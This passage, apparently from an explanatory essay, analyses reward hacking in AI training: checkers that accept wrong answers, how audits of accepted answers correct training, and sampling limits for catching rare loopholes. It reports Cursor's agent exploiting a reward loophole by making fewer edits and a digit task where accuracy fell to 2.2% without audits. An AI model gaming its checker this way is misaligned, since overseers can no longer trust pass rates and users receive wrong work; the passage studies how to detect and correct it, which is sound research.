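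The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every such world, but a monitor may still work well on a particular task. Cursor's engineers noticed that their agent was making fewer edits and recognised a loophole, but they knew something about programming that the reward did not include. Reading an answer and seeing that it is nonsense counts as a small audit.

### What audits add

Auditing an accepted answer rules out every possible world inconsistent with the audit's result. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training update. The correction reduces the false acceptances that the audits found, but only in directions that do not immediately change the rise in the pass rate. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the rate of right answers equals the pass rate minus the rate of false acceptances, so any fall in false acceptances caused by the correction comes with an equal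 rise in right answers.

Their guarantee requires the audits to cover every false acceptance the policy produces, and the correction to stay stronger than the pressure to produce them. In practice, partial coverage may be enough. In the digit task, accuracy was 2.2% without audits, 95.2% when the team audited a random quarter of accepted answers, and 97.2% when it audited all of them.

An audit of a random sample can estimate how many false acceptances a full audit would find, because each one found in the sample can count for several. If every answer has a one in four chance of being audited, each false acceptance found counts as four, and the estimate is right on average. If the chance is one in a thousand, each counts as a thousand, so the estimate varies widely from sample to sample. The guarantee of being right on average does not cover answers that the audit could never select.

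Rare false acceptances are hard to find this way. If a share f of passes is wrong, the chance that n random audits all miss them is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 1%, 100 audits find nothing 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 to bring that down to 5%. A loophole that appears in one pass in 10,000 would need about 30,000 audits to reach the same 5%, yet training could make it common. A clean round of audits before training is therefore weak protection, and it is better to repeat the audits as the policy changes.

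If a stronger checker accepts only attempts that the ordinary one also accepts, designers can save effort by running the stronger checker only on passes, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) does. But auditing a fixed fraction of passes takes more work as the policy passes more often. Auditing only passes also can't measure false rejections, if there are any.

### Assumptions that real systems break

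Moya and colleagues assume that the checker never rejects a good attempt, that it does not change, and that every update follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Mathematics checkers break the first assumption whenever they reject a right answer because of its notation. True success can then fall even while false acceptances are falling. This happens if the share of attempts that are good but rejected shrinks by more than the share that are good and accepted grows.

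Few checkers stay fixed for long. Cursor changed its reward after finding loopholes, and developers retrain model judges and add tests. The mix of tasks also changes, as it would if a phone line like NJFun's opened to tourists. Either change can alter the pass rate or the true success rate before the policy learns anything new.

Training also estimates its gradients from small groups of attempts, often divides by their standard deviation and caps the size of each update. The digit experiment used ordinary sampled training and still produced the predicted collapse, so that result may not require exact gradients. However, the guarantees haven't been extended to such training, and Russo's assumption of exact imitation is equally idealised.

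The limits on training depend on knowledge that designers seldom have. They might estimate r by auditing the untrained policy, but if the trained policy does something the untrained one never did, χ² is infinite and Laidlaw's formula gives no guarantee. Exploration is useful because it finds new behaviour, so this is a serious restriction for agents that can write and run their own programs.

The accounting identity holds despite all these problems, but applying it requires deciding, yes or no, whether each attempt met the goal. That decision depends on whose goal the auditor uses, as with the GP patient who got a prompt appointment but not with her own doctor.
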